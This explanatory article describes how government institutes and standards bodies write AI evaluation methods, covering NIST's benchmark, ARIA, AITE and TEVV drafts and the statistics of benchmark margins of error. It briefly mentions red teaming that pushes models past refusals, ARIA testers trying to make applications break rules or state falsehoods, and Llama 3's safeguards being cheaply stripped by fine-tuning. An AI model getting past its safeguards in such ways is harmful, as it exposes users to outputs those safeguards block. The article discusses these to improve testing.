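# Official methods for evaluating AI: how government institutes and standards bodies write them, and what they rest on

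## What does it mean to write down an official method for testing AI, and who does it?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model or system, meant to support a claim about what it can do or how it behaves. Companies evaluate models before release, governments evaluate them to judge security risks, and buyers evaluate them to choose between products. Since 2023, government institutes, the European Union and international standards bodies have begun to write documents on how to choose the questions, put them to the model and score the answers, and on what to report.

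Paskov, Berglund and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 working paper, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tie their safety measures to evaluation scores. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate any general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", and allows fines for those that don't comply. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* observed that no standards existed at the time to ensure the quality of the tests.

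### One small test and the choices inside it

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model, a program that answers text with text, is good at mathematical reasoning. She collects 200 word problems from school textbooks and sends each one to the model with the instruction "Solve the problem and give the final answer as a number". She then compares the model's answers with an answer key, counts 120 matches, and reports a score of 60%.

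That result depends on the choice of problems, the instruction and the scoring rule. The model may have seen the textbook problems during training, in which case its score partly reflects memory. Changing the instruction, for example by telling the model to show its working before answering, may change the score. Paskov and colleagues cite several studies in which the phrasing of questions or the structure of a test changed results substantially. The scoring rule must specify whether "one half" matches "0.5" and whether a refusal to answer counts as a mistake.

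Even the percentage depends on a decision about scoring, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving any given problem on each try, independently of its other tries, and the evaluator allows five tries per problem. The average over all tries is then about 60%. If a problem counts as solved when at least three of the five answers are right, the expected score is 68%. If one right answer is enough, a rule called pass@5, the expected score is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The 60% measures how often the model succeeds on a single try, while the 99% measures how often it succeeds at least once in five, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell which rule produced it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government members, warns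 evaluators that this choice affects what they are measuring.

A real test has the same parts. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which Scale AI built with a US government centre. Experts curated its 600 chemistry questions, whose answers could serve good or harmful ends, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. They answered correctly about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Scale kept the questions private because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. One of its stated aims was to find out how much a model could help a novice. Accuracy scores are relevant to that, but how far a novice would get in a laboratory with the model's answers still has to be inferred.

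### Terms that recur in the official texts

A *benchmark*, such as DualChem, is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. (The International Network's guide calls the set of tasks an "evaluation" and notes that others say "benchmark".) *Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, for instance by persuading it to answer a request it had refused. *Elicitation* means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. The evaluator in the example would be doing this if she rewrote her instruction until the model stopped misreading it.

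A *construct* is the abstract property a test is meant to measure, and *construct validity* is the degree to which the test measures it. In the example, the construct is mathematical reasoning, but the test counts correct answers to textbook problems. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, use nearly the same example to show how people claim more than a test supports. They write that many evaluations are reported without a precise statement of what was measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

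Three further kinds of quality turn up again and again:

- *Internal validity* is freedom of a result from errors of method within the test setting. A faulty answer key would damage it, and so would too few questions to separate a real difference from chance.
- *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. Paskov and colleagues give the case of Meta's Llama 3. Meta tested how readily the model complied with harmful requests, but users could cheaply strip out its safeguards by further training, so the result was a poor guide to the risk in the world.
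- *Reproducibility* is the ability of others to obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

These terms have a history in the social sciences, and the boundaries between them are not fixed. Paskov and colleagues place construct validity inside external validity, whereas the International Network's guide treats the two as related but distinct. The distinction is worth keeping because a test can measure textbook arithmetic very well and still give little evidence of how a model will behave as a bookkeeper. Paskov and colleagues also proposed a fourth quality, portability, meaning that different organisations can run the same test on their own equipment. According to the Network's guide, the EU's code of practice calls for the other three.

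### Who writes the methods

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, does this work. It houses a small centre that has had three names. The centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page of that title. The last change followed a September 2026 presidential order that directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

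The centre has no power to compel anyone. Its mandate, as NIST sets it out, is to help industry develop voluntary standards and to test models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards, so the centre has to promote a national industry as well as develop measurement methods. Its position is currently weak. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still writes guidance, and later that month it released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven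 Uplift* (NIST, 2026), on "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user.

The International Network links institutes of this kind across borders. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the American centre's had six months before. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The Network published a list of key practices and open questions in February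 2026. It published the longer guide around the time of a meeting in Seoul, which the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI).

In the European Union, outside experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, oversaw the work. The code's Safety and Security chapter contains the rules on evaluation.

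The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work on AI through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Its 42119 series covers the testing of AI and, according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), includes two parts on red teaming. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write standards to support the AI Act.

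| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems |
| November 2023 | The United States announces its AI Safety Institute |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| November 2024 | Ten government members form the International Network |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears |
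| December 2025 | The International Network changes its name |
| January 2026 | CAISI releases its draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2 |
| February 2026 | The Network lists key practices and open questions |
| July 2026 | The Network issues its best-practice guide |
| August 2026 | NIST releases a draft framework for custom-built evaluations, NIST AI 200-2 |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
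| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard for the AI Act appears |
| November 2026 | CAISSI releases its draft on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801 |

Not every official method is public. Anyone can read NIST's August draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage procedure that lets an organisation build tests for its own purposes. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models that same month, but it had still not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outside researchers cannot check an unpublished method against the evidence.

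The four groups that write these methods overlap more than a list of them suggests. The Network's guide builds on CAISI's draft, and NIST remarked that the "preliminary consensus" among Network members reflected many of CAISI's efforts. NIST is also preparing a text on AI testing. Under the plan NIST outlined, the text will go to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, which may then propose it as an international project. The EU is a member of the Network. When two official documents recommend the same practice, both may have drawn it from the same source, in which case the second document adds little evidence that the practice is sound.

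### From guidance to law

*Voluntary guidance*, such as NIST's drafts, has the least legal force, and an evaluator who ignores it breaks no rule. A *best-practice document* like the Network's has the backing of several governments, but evaluators have no legal duty to follow it either.

A *code of practice* is more closely tied to the law. A company can decline to sign the EU's Code, but the AI Act's duty to evaluate still applies. The Commission presents the Code as a practical way to comply with the Act.

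The next documents come from formal standards bodies. ISO defines a standard, in the wording that NIST quotes, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". An *International Standard* must pass the full approval procedure. A *technical specification* has a lower approval threshold, and ISO and IEC use it where a subject is still developing. Both are voluntary until a contract or a law refers to them, so a code tied to a statute can matter more to a company than an International Standard that no statute cites.

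A *harmonised standard* has the highest official status. The Commission requests it, the European standards bodies write it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard counts as meeting the parts of the law the standard covers, unless the regulator shows otherwise. Lawyers call this a *presumption of conformity*.

Only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated that month, records that CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models. The Code fills that gap, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity.

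### Three kinds of agreement

A method's legal force does not show how well supported it is, since a binding rule can rest on thin evidence and a voluntary one can rest on decades of experiment. The central question about the official methods is whether they record what scientists have established or settle by convention what science has left open. Answering it requires distinguishing three kinds of agreement.

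*Scientific consensus* is agreement among researchers best explained by shared evidence. *Stakeholder consensus* is agreement among interested parties reached under a standards body's procedure. The parties may include scientists, but companies and public agencies also take part, and NIST describes government agencies in the American system as "one set of stakeholders among many". An *administrative convention* is a rule set so that people can act the same way when evidence does not single out one choice.

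A rule can be useful even if it is only a convention. No experiment could show that the metre is the correct unit of length, but people who share it can build parts that fit together. AI testing needs conventions too, because laboratories that use different scoring rules cannot compare their scores. Almost any common rule would be an improvement.

When someone presents a convention as a finding, people stop asking whether another choice would be better, and an evaluator who departs from the convention for good reason looks incompetent. The American change of vocabulary is an example. A government may call its subject what it likes, but President Trump defended "super intelligence" as "a much more accurate term". Giella notes, however, that developers typically use "super intelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

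The phrase "best practice" can cause the same confusion, since it can mean the practice that works best or the one that most people have agreed to follow. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from NIST's CAISI, acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and asked readers which of the practices in it are established and which are still emerging. Keller and colleagues, writing for CAISI, list as open questions how evaluators can develop construct validity and how sensitive benchmark results are to the choice of prompt. Yet NIST's slides of March 2026 include methods and metrics for testing among the topics that are urgently needed and ready for standardization. The two positions are compatible, because an industry may need a common rule before anyone knows the best one. But a rule adopted for that reason is a convention,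 at least until there is evidence to support it.

Sometimes a single piece of advice contains both kinds of rule. The International Network's guide tells evaluators to use separate questions for elicitation and for the final score. This is well founded, because settings tuned to particular questions will inflate the model's score on those questions. The guide also suggests reserving 20 to 30% of the items for the final score, but describes these percentages in a footnote as a rule of thumb.

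## What does NIST tell an evaluator to do?

NIST's most detailed advice on running a test is in NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI released as a draft on January 30, 2026. NIST wrote it for technical staff at companies that build or use AI systems and at outside firms that test them. It covers tests in which a program gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results.

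AI 800-2 builds on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide that divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In an early NIST draft, the Measure function has organisations choose metrics for their most significant risks and document the risks they will not measure. That left open how to carry out a test, which AI 800-2 partly addresses with nine numbered practices in three groups.

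### The nine practices in one example

Suppose an online shoe shop wants a language model to handle refund requests. The model would work as an *agent*, meaning it can take actions through software, in this case looking up orders and issuing refunds. The shop is choosing between two models.

Practice 1.1 is to define the objective. "Find out which model is better at customer support" is too vague. CAISI wants evaluators to write down how they will use the result and what capability they are measuring, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). The shop might write that the result will decide whether a model may issue refunds under $100 without a staff member. The capability it measures, or construct, might be "grants the refunds that our policy allows and refuses the others". The shop also has to decide whether it cares about average or worst-case behaviour.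 An average is enough for planning how many staff to keep, but a shop worried about fraud needs to know about the most expensive mistakes. CAISI lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

Practice 1.2 is to select benchmarks that meet the objective. One candidate is τ-bench, which consists of customer-service tasks. Under CAISI's advice, the shop records whether a benchmark measures the construct directly or only by proxy. τ-bench is a proxy here, because its tasks do not follow this shop's refund policy. The shop also considers contamination, the risk that a model's training data included the test items. NIST lists how to determine the extent of that overlap as an open research question, so the shop could follow the advice carefully and still not know how much of the benchmark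 the model was trained on.

Some of what the shop wants to know may not suit a benchmark. Smith reports that CAISI considers automated benchmarks most useful for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. A refund decision fits that description, but calming an angry customer does not, so the shop would need people to judge how well the AI does it.

Practice 2.1 is to design the evaluation protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. The Princeton University researchers list four design principles from the draft:

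- *Comparability*: the shop scores both models by the same rules.
- *External validity*: the test messages resemble real ones, with typing errors and missing order numbers.
- *Cost control*: the shop decides how many attempts to pay for, and how much computation a model may spend on each answer. A model that "thinks" longer often scores higher, so a test at the most expensive setting would flatter a model that the shop means to run at a cheap one.
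- *Performance optimisation* (NIST's name for elicitation): the shop tunes its prompts and settings before it scores the models.

The first and last of these can conflict. If the shop tunes the instructions separately for each model, the models no longer face the same test, but if it gives both the same instructions, it may favour the model they happen to suit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on CAISI's draft in its best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide addresses this conflict by recommending that evaluators always keep the scoring the same and let the purpose of the test determine how far to standardise the prompts.

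The protocol also covers whether the model has internet access. A support agent might need the web to track a parcel, but a model with web access might also find the benchmark's answers there. According to Smith, CAISI treats the decision about access as especially important.

The next three practices cover running the test. Under Practice 2.2, the shop writes the evaluation code, which here has to imitate the order system and check which refunds the model issued. Under Practice 2.3, it runs the test and tracks the results so it can compare them with a later run when the supplier updates the model. Under Practice 2.4, it debugs the evaluation. When the model fails a task, the shop checks whether the model or the test was wrong. The Princeton researchers found that some answer keys in τ-bench were incorrect, which made an agent that had confidently solved the task look overconfident.

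Practice 3.1 is statistical analysis. If one model handles 82% of 200 requests correctly, with one attempt at each, the shop following this practice also reports the uncertainty, which is about five percentage points either way. The score is uncertain because the model may answer the same request differently next time, and because a different 200 requests would have given a different score. NIST AI 800-3, a separate publication, covers the calculation. CAISI warns that the margin may leave out other sources of variation, such as the format of the prompt.

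Practice 3.2 is to share the details and data. For the shop, this means publishing its settings and, where it can, the result for each item as well as the total. CAISI also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, as an emerging practice. Practice 3.3 is to make qualified claims. "Model A handles refunds accurately" becomes "Model A followed the benchmark's refund rules in 82% of 200 simulated requests, give or take five points, without internet access". A manager who reads the second version can see that the test did not use the shop's own refund policy.

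### Emerging or existing?

Most of this advice sounds like common sense, but NIST does not claim that experiments support it. NIST calls the advice "preliminary best practices" and attributes it to measurement research "at NIST and beyond" and to CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations, whose models CAISI has helped to evaluate. People who have run many tests will know a good deal about what goes wrong in them, so their experience is a reasonable place to start. But outsiders will find it hard to check, and the companies involved have an interest in how others test their products.

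CAISI's request that commenters sort the practices into "emerging" and "existing" fits this modest claim, since an agency that could point to a consensus would have little need to ask. The request is also mainly about how widely evaluators use each practice. If evaluators had reported scores without a margin of error for years, that would count as an existing practice. Releasing transcripts may prove very useful even though few evaluators do it yet. So even a complete set of replies would not show which practices rest on evidence and which rest on habit.

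CAISI said it did not plan to publish the feedback, although the emails may be subject to disclosure. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on submissions that commenters posted themselves.

### What the commenters wanted changed

The Princeton researchers' main complaint was that the draft mostly covers *capability*, what a model can do, when a buyer also needs to know about *reliability*. Suppose, for example, that the shop tries two agents on 100 refund tasks and both score 70%. Agent A always solves the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task on every run. If the shop runs each task five times, Agent A will solve 70 tasks on all five runs, while Agent B should solve about 17 on average (100 × 0.7⁵). The shop can give the 30 tasks that Agent A fails to its staff, but it can't predict which tasks Agent B will fail.

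An evaluator cannot tell these agents apart from a single run. The draft mentions the number of trials per item, but according to the Princeton University researchers it treats this as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement and reliability to be a fifth design principle. They divided reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changes in wording or conditions, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad its failures are). For the shop, safety could matter more than the average. When the researchers examined τ-bench transcripts, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models. This was also why they wanted NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a precondition for evaluating an agent's safety.

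Their evidence came from 14 models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, more than 500 benchmark runs and twelve measures of reliability. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers called these findings preliminary and noted that they used few benchmarks. The newest of those models is now about a year old, so the gap between the two trends may have changed. The case for repeated runs holds either way, because the two agents in the example would look identical after one run.

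Repeating tasks still means testing fewer of them. If the shop can run 500 conversations, it can try 500 different tasks once or 100 tasks five times. The first plan gives a better estimate of average performance across all the requests customers might make, while the second gives a better picture of consistency. The better choice depends on the decision the shop has to make, so a universal requirement of five runs would be a convention.

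A coalition of 18 civil rights and civil society organisations, headed by the National Fair Housing Alliance, raised a different objection in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models showed racial bias when recommending houses, for instance by steering buyers towards particular areas. It concluded that the most important decisions come in the first group of practices, where an evaluator chooses what to measure. If nobody thinks of discrimination at that stage, careful work in the later steps will not reveal it.

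The coalition wanted Practice 1.1 to name two kinds of discrimination that an evaluator should look for in high-stakes uses such as housing, lending and employment. *Disparate treatment* means that a model gives different answers to identical requests from people in different protected groups. The shoe shop could test for it by sending the same refund request under different names. *Disparate impact* means that outcomes differ between groups even when the model applies the same rule to everyone. For example, a model that requires complaints to be clearly written might refuse more refunds to people whose first language isn't English. The coalition also wanted Practice 1.2 to have evaluators document whether a benchmark can detect such differences. The signatories argued that most existing benchmarks can't, because they weren't designed to do so.

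NFHA and its co-signatories also asked NIST to recommend human review, red teaming and field testing alongside automated benchmarks in high-stakes uses, and to require monitoring after release. In the housing test, automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty prompt templates, which people found when they went through the raw data. NFHA also worried about its "judge", the language model that graded the answers, because the test stops working if the supplier withdraws that model. The letter gives no scores from the housing test, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong in a test than of how biased the models were. Some of its requests also go beyond what the draft could do, such as the one for "mandatory" assessments, since NIST's guidance is voluntary.

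The Box Commons, a smaller group, noted in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results, and asked CAISI to consider readers without technical training.

The comment period ended on March 31, 2026. No final version had appeared by early December, so it is unclear which of these requests CAISI accepted. The International Network's guide, published in July, still links to the January draft. NIST has meanwhile begun a new series, SP 2400, in which "SI" replaces "AI" following the presidential order that Giella describes. The series' November drafts include a NIST draft on uplift and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a vocabulary of attacks on AI systems. A final AI 800-2 may well come out under another number.

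### NIST's other ways of testing

AI 800-2 is one of several approaches at NIST, and each would give the shop a different test. ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, puts more weight on how people use a system. According to the abstract in NIST's *Search Publications* listing, five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot. NIST (2025) tested the applications with fixed prompts ("model testing"), with people trying to break the applications' rules (red teaming), and with people using them for ordinary purposes (field testing).

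The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. In one, an application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. In another, red teamers tried to make a travel advice application confidently state false information. In the third, they tried to get a meal planning application to give recipes containing ingredients that the user had to avoid. Annotators judged 508 conversations. The judging was difficult. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times.

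NIST combined these judgements with the testers' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. One meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming, 2.80 in field testing and 6.30 overall. In all three examples that NIST printed, the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores, although the scores beneath those are averages. If NIST had averaged the three test scores as well, the meal planner would have received about 4.2. Taking the highest score is cautious, and sensible if the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but the meal planner's overall score rests on only eight fixed prompts, one of which was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". NIST says it intends to explore other ways of weighting the evidence.

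The pilot also departed from Practice 1.1, which CAISI would recommend two months later and under which an evaluator defines the construct before testing. In the ARIA pilot, NIST matched its questions to the construct after testing, and it has since said this step could move to the design phase. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, says "a single number" is often not enough to describe performance. ARIA still produces one, but it also shows the scores used to calculate it.

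NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE, on July 27, 2026. Data providers submit datasets that they have never made public, each with a task. Developers submit models, and NIST supplies common metrics and scoring. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, NIST scheduled the first tests for August, on image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Developers cannot see the data because NIST wants to prevent contamination, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This gives much firmer protection than the shop could get from a public benchmark. However, outsiders found the errors in τ-bench's answer key because they could look at it, and nobody outside AITE can check the sequestered data in the same way.

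NIST's draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released the following month, has organisations build their own assessments. The name combines "test, evaluation, verification and validation" with the idea of an athletic contest with several events. A system goes through "events" and "tools", which produce data grouped into "blocks" tied to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Corporate Compliance Insights lists the four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The shoe shop could use this framework to test its own refund policy, for example by combining simulated requests with a trial on real customers and a review by its lawyers. But two shops that followed the framework could build tests so different that their scores couldn't be compared.

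| Approach | Who designs the test | Who runs it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Usually the makers of an existing benchmark | The evaluator | Draft; comments closed in March |
| ARIA | NIST | NIST, with human testers | Pilot completed; report published in November 2025 |
| AITE | Data providers and NIST | NIST | Launched in July, with first tests scheduled for August |
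| AI 200-2 | The organisation that needs the answer | The same organisation | Draft; comments closed in October |

NIST staff are trying out other tools. In an April webinar, NIST (2026) presented "measurement probes" for agents, programs that pick out each claim in an AI's answer and check it against the source material. The shop could use one to catch an agent that invents a refund rule. In the same slides, NIST asks audience members what measurement problems they have.

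### Does a settled method need so many forms?

Much of the variety in NIST's approaches comes from evaluators' different needs, not from disagreement about science. A model's score on fixed tasks doesn't measure customers' experience of it. A laboratory comparing image models needs to test them all on the same secret data, while a shop with its own refund policy needs a test that fits that policy.

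But the approaches also differ on choices they all face. CAISI encourages evaluators to share data, while AITE depends on withholding it. The ARIA pilot let the worst of three results determine the overall score, whereas the Princeton researchers had to ask CAISI to recommend reporting worst-case results alongside the average. Each choice has good reasons on both sides, and the right answer may depend on the evaluation's purpose. In a settled field, an evaluator could look up which answer suits which purpose, and why. CAISI has begun to provide this by describing when automated benchmarks are suitable, but it also asked commenters when these benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods.

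Even the vocabulary is still under discussion. In August 2026, NIST's first question to readers of AI 200-2 was about the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, the four words in the framework's name. A year earlier, NIST had published an outline for an overarching standard on the same subject, meant to help people design a suitable approach for each system. The shoe shop would want to read that standard first, but NIST began work on the individual methods before it was finished.

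## How does NIST say the uncertainty of a benchmark score should be calculated?

In the last section, the shoe shop reported a margin of error of about five points, which allowed for chance in both the model's answers and the choice of requests. Whether the margin should include chance in the choice of requests depends on what the shop wants its score to describe. NIST addresses this question in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues.

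NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance across all potential items similar to those. In a school exam, the first would be a pupil's mark on this year's paper, and the second her average mark over every paper the examiners might have set. Evaluators usually estimate both with the same average, and according to NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of AI 800-3, they may not make clear which one they are estimating. The average is a valid estimate of either, but each needs its own margin of error.

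### Three margins for one score

Suppose the shop tests an agent on 100 refund requests, ten times each. The agent has a 90% chance of handling each of the 60 easy requests correctly and a 40% chance with each of the 40 hard ones. Its expected score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%.

If the shop cares only about these 100 requests, the only randomness in the score comes from the agent's answers. One try at a request with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for an easy request and 0.24 for a hard one, or 0.15 on average. Dividing that average by the 1,000 tries and taking the square root gives a standard error (the typical distance between a score and the true value) of 1.2 points. A 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 2.4 points.

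If the shop wants to know about refund requests in general, it must treat the 100 requests as a sample, since another 100 might include 50 hard ones. The success probabilities vary around 70% with a variance of 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3², or 0.06. The shop adds the variance from chance that remains after averaging ten tries per request, 0.15 / 10 = 0.015. It then divides the total, 0.075, by the 100 requests and not by the 1,000 tries, because repeating a request doesn't add a new one to the sample. The margin is 5.4 points.

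Treating all 1,000 tries as independent would make the margin for refund requests in general about half as wide as it should be. The formula for a simple proportion, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), leads to a margin of 2.8 points, which would be correct if the shop had tried 1,000 different requests once each. For the test it ran, an interval of that width would contain the true value only about 70% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warned against pooling repeated answers in this way.

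Extra testing also affects the two margins differently:

| Test | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, 1 try each | 7.6 points | 9.0 points |
| 100 requests, 10 tries each | 2.4 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 requests, 100 tries each | 0.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 requests, 1 try each | 2.4 points | 2.8 points |

However often the shop repeats the same 100 requests, its margin for generalized accuracy will never fall below 4.8 points. It needs more requests.

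The shop doesn't know the agent's true probabilities, but it can estimate the margin for generalized accuracy without them. It averages the ten tries at each request, then calculates the standard error from the spread of the 100 averages. NIST calls methods of this kind "regression-free". *scBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data, uses the same procedure with 394 problems and three runs of each. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes how the maintainers of a public collection of tests choose the number of runs. They start with 100 random items and ten runs, and follow Miller's rule that more runs stop being worthwhile once the chance variation left within items is small compared with the variation between them. For the shop, these figures are 0.015 and 0.06, so it could stop at ten runs.

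Miller also advises against the shortcut of turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its answers. Suppose the 100 requests were yes-or-no questions that the agent answered in one word. At zero temperature it would always give its more likely answer, so it would get the 60 easy ones right and the 40 hard ones wrong every time. Its score would drop to 60%, and the margin for generalized accuracy would grow to 9.6 points.

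### Is one model better than another?

A lead that exceeds the margin of error for benchmark accuracy can fall within it for generalized accuracy. Suppose a second agent scores 74% on the same requests and its results vary to the same extent. For benchmark accuracy, the margin on the difference is √2 × 2.4, or 3.4 points, so the four-point lead is probably real. For generalized accuracy, the same calculation gives 7.6 points, so the lead could easily come from the choice of requests. NIST points out such pairs in its own results.

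The 7.6-point margin is too wide, however, because the calculation doesn't account for both agents facing the same requests. If they struggle with the same ones, a hard set of requests lowers both scores, and part of that effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends calculating the margin from the difference between the agents' scores on each request. If the agents' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5 across requests, the margin falls to 5.9 points, which is still too wide to tell which agent is better.

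Comparing more models also produces more false differences. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, ordinary 95% intervals would show differences in about a dozen pairs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a software package that widens the intervals to allow for this and marks statistical ties in the ranking.

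### The mixed model

NIST's main proposal is that evaluators consider a *generalized linear mixed model*, or GLMM. For one AI model answering many items, its simplest form is:

logit P(correct on item i) = μ + uᵢ

P is the probability of a correct answer on one try. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), so a probability of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 40% becomes −0.4. Statisticians use this scale because it has no upper or lower limit, so adding the terms cannot produce a probability above 100%. The average level, μ, is the logit for an item of average difficulty. The item effect, uᵢ, is how much easier or harder item i is than average, and it is positive for easier items. The evaluator assumes that the item effects are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and software estimates μ and the width of the curve from the results. The model is called "mixed"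 because it combines a fixed quantity, μ, with random ones.

For the refund agent, μ is about 1.16, and the item effects are +1.04 for the easy requests and −1.56 for the hard ones. Converting μ into a probability gives 76%, which is the agent's chance of success on a request of average difficulty, not its average chance over all requests. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator has to average the probabilities over the bell curve. A curve with the same centre and spread as the shop's requests gives about 71%. The true figure is 70%, and the estimate is slightly off because the shop's requests fall into two clumps, which a bell curve describes poorly.

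CAISI already ranks AI systems with a closely related statistical model from item response theory, a branch of psychological testing. This model sets the logit equal to a system's capability minus the item's difficulty. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted the equation to 35 AI systems on 16 benchmarks. It estimated capability at 800 ± 28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1260 ± 28 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

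The mathematics is much older than language models. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) repeats Clark's 1973 warning about experiments on language. One researcher wants to show that people perform a task better with nouns than with verbs, and another wants to show the reverse. Each picks a few nouns and verbs at random. Both may find statistical support, because their calculations treat the chosen words as the only ones that matter. Language researchers later adopted mixed models, which treat both the people and the words as samples. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) dates the change to the preceding ten years. NIST acknowledges that few AI evaluators use generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), though there are recent examples. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a random effect for each prompt because the researchers gave models the same prompts under several conditions.

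### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried their approach on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier language models from three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

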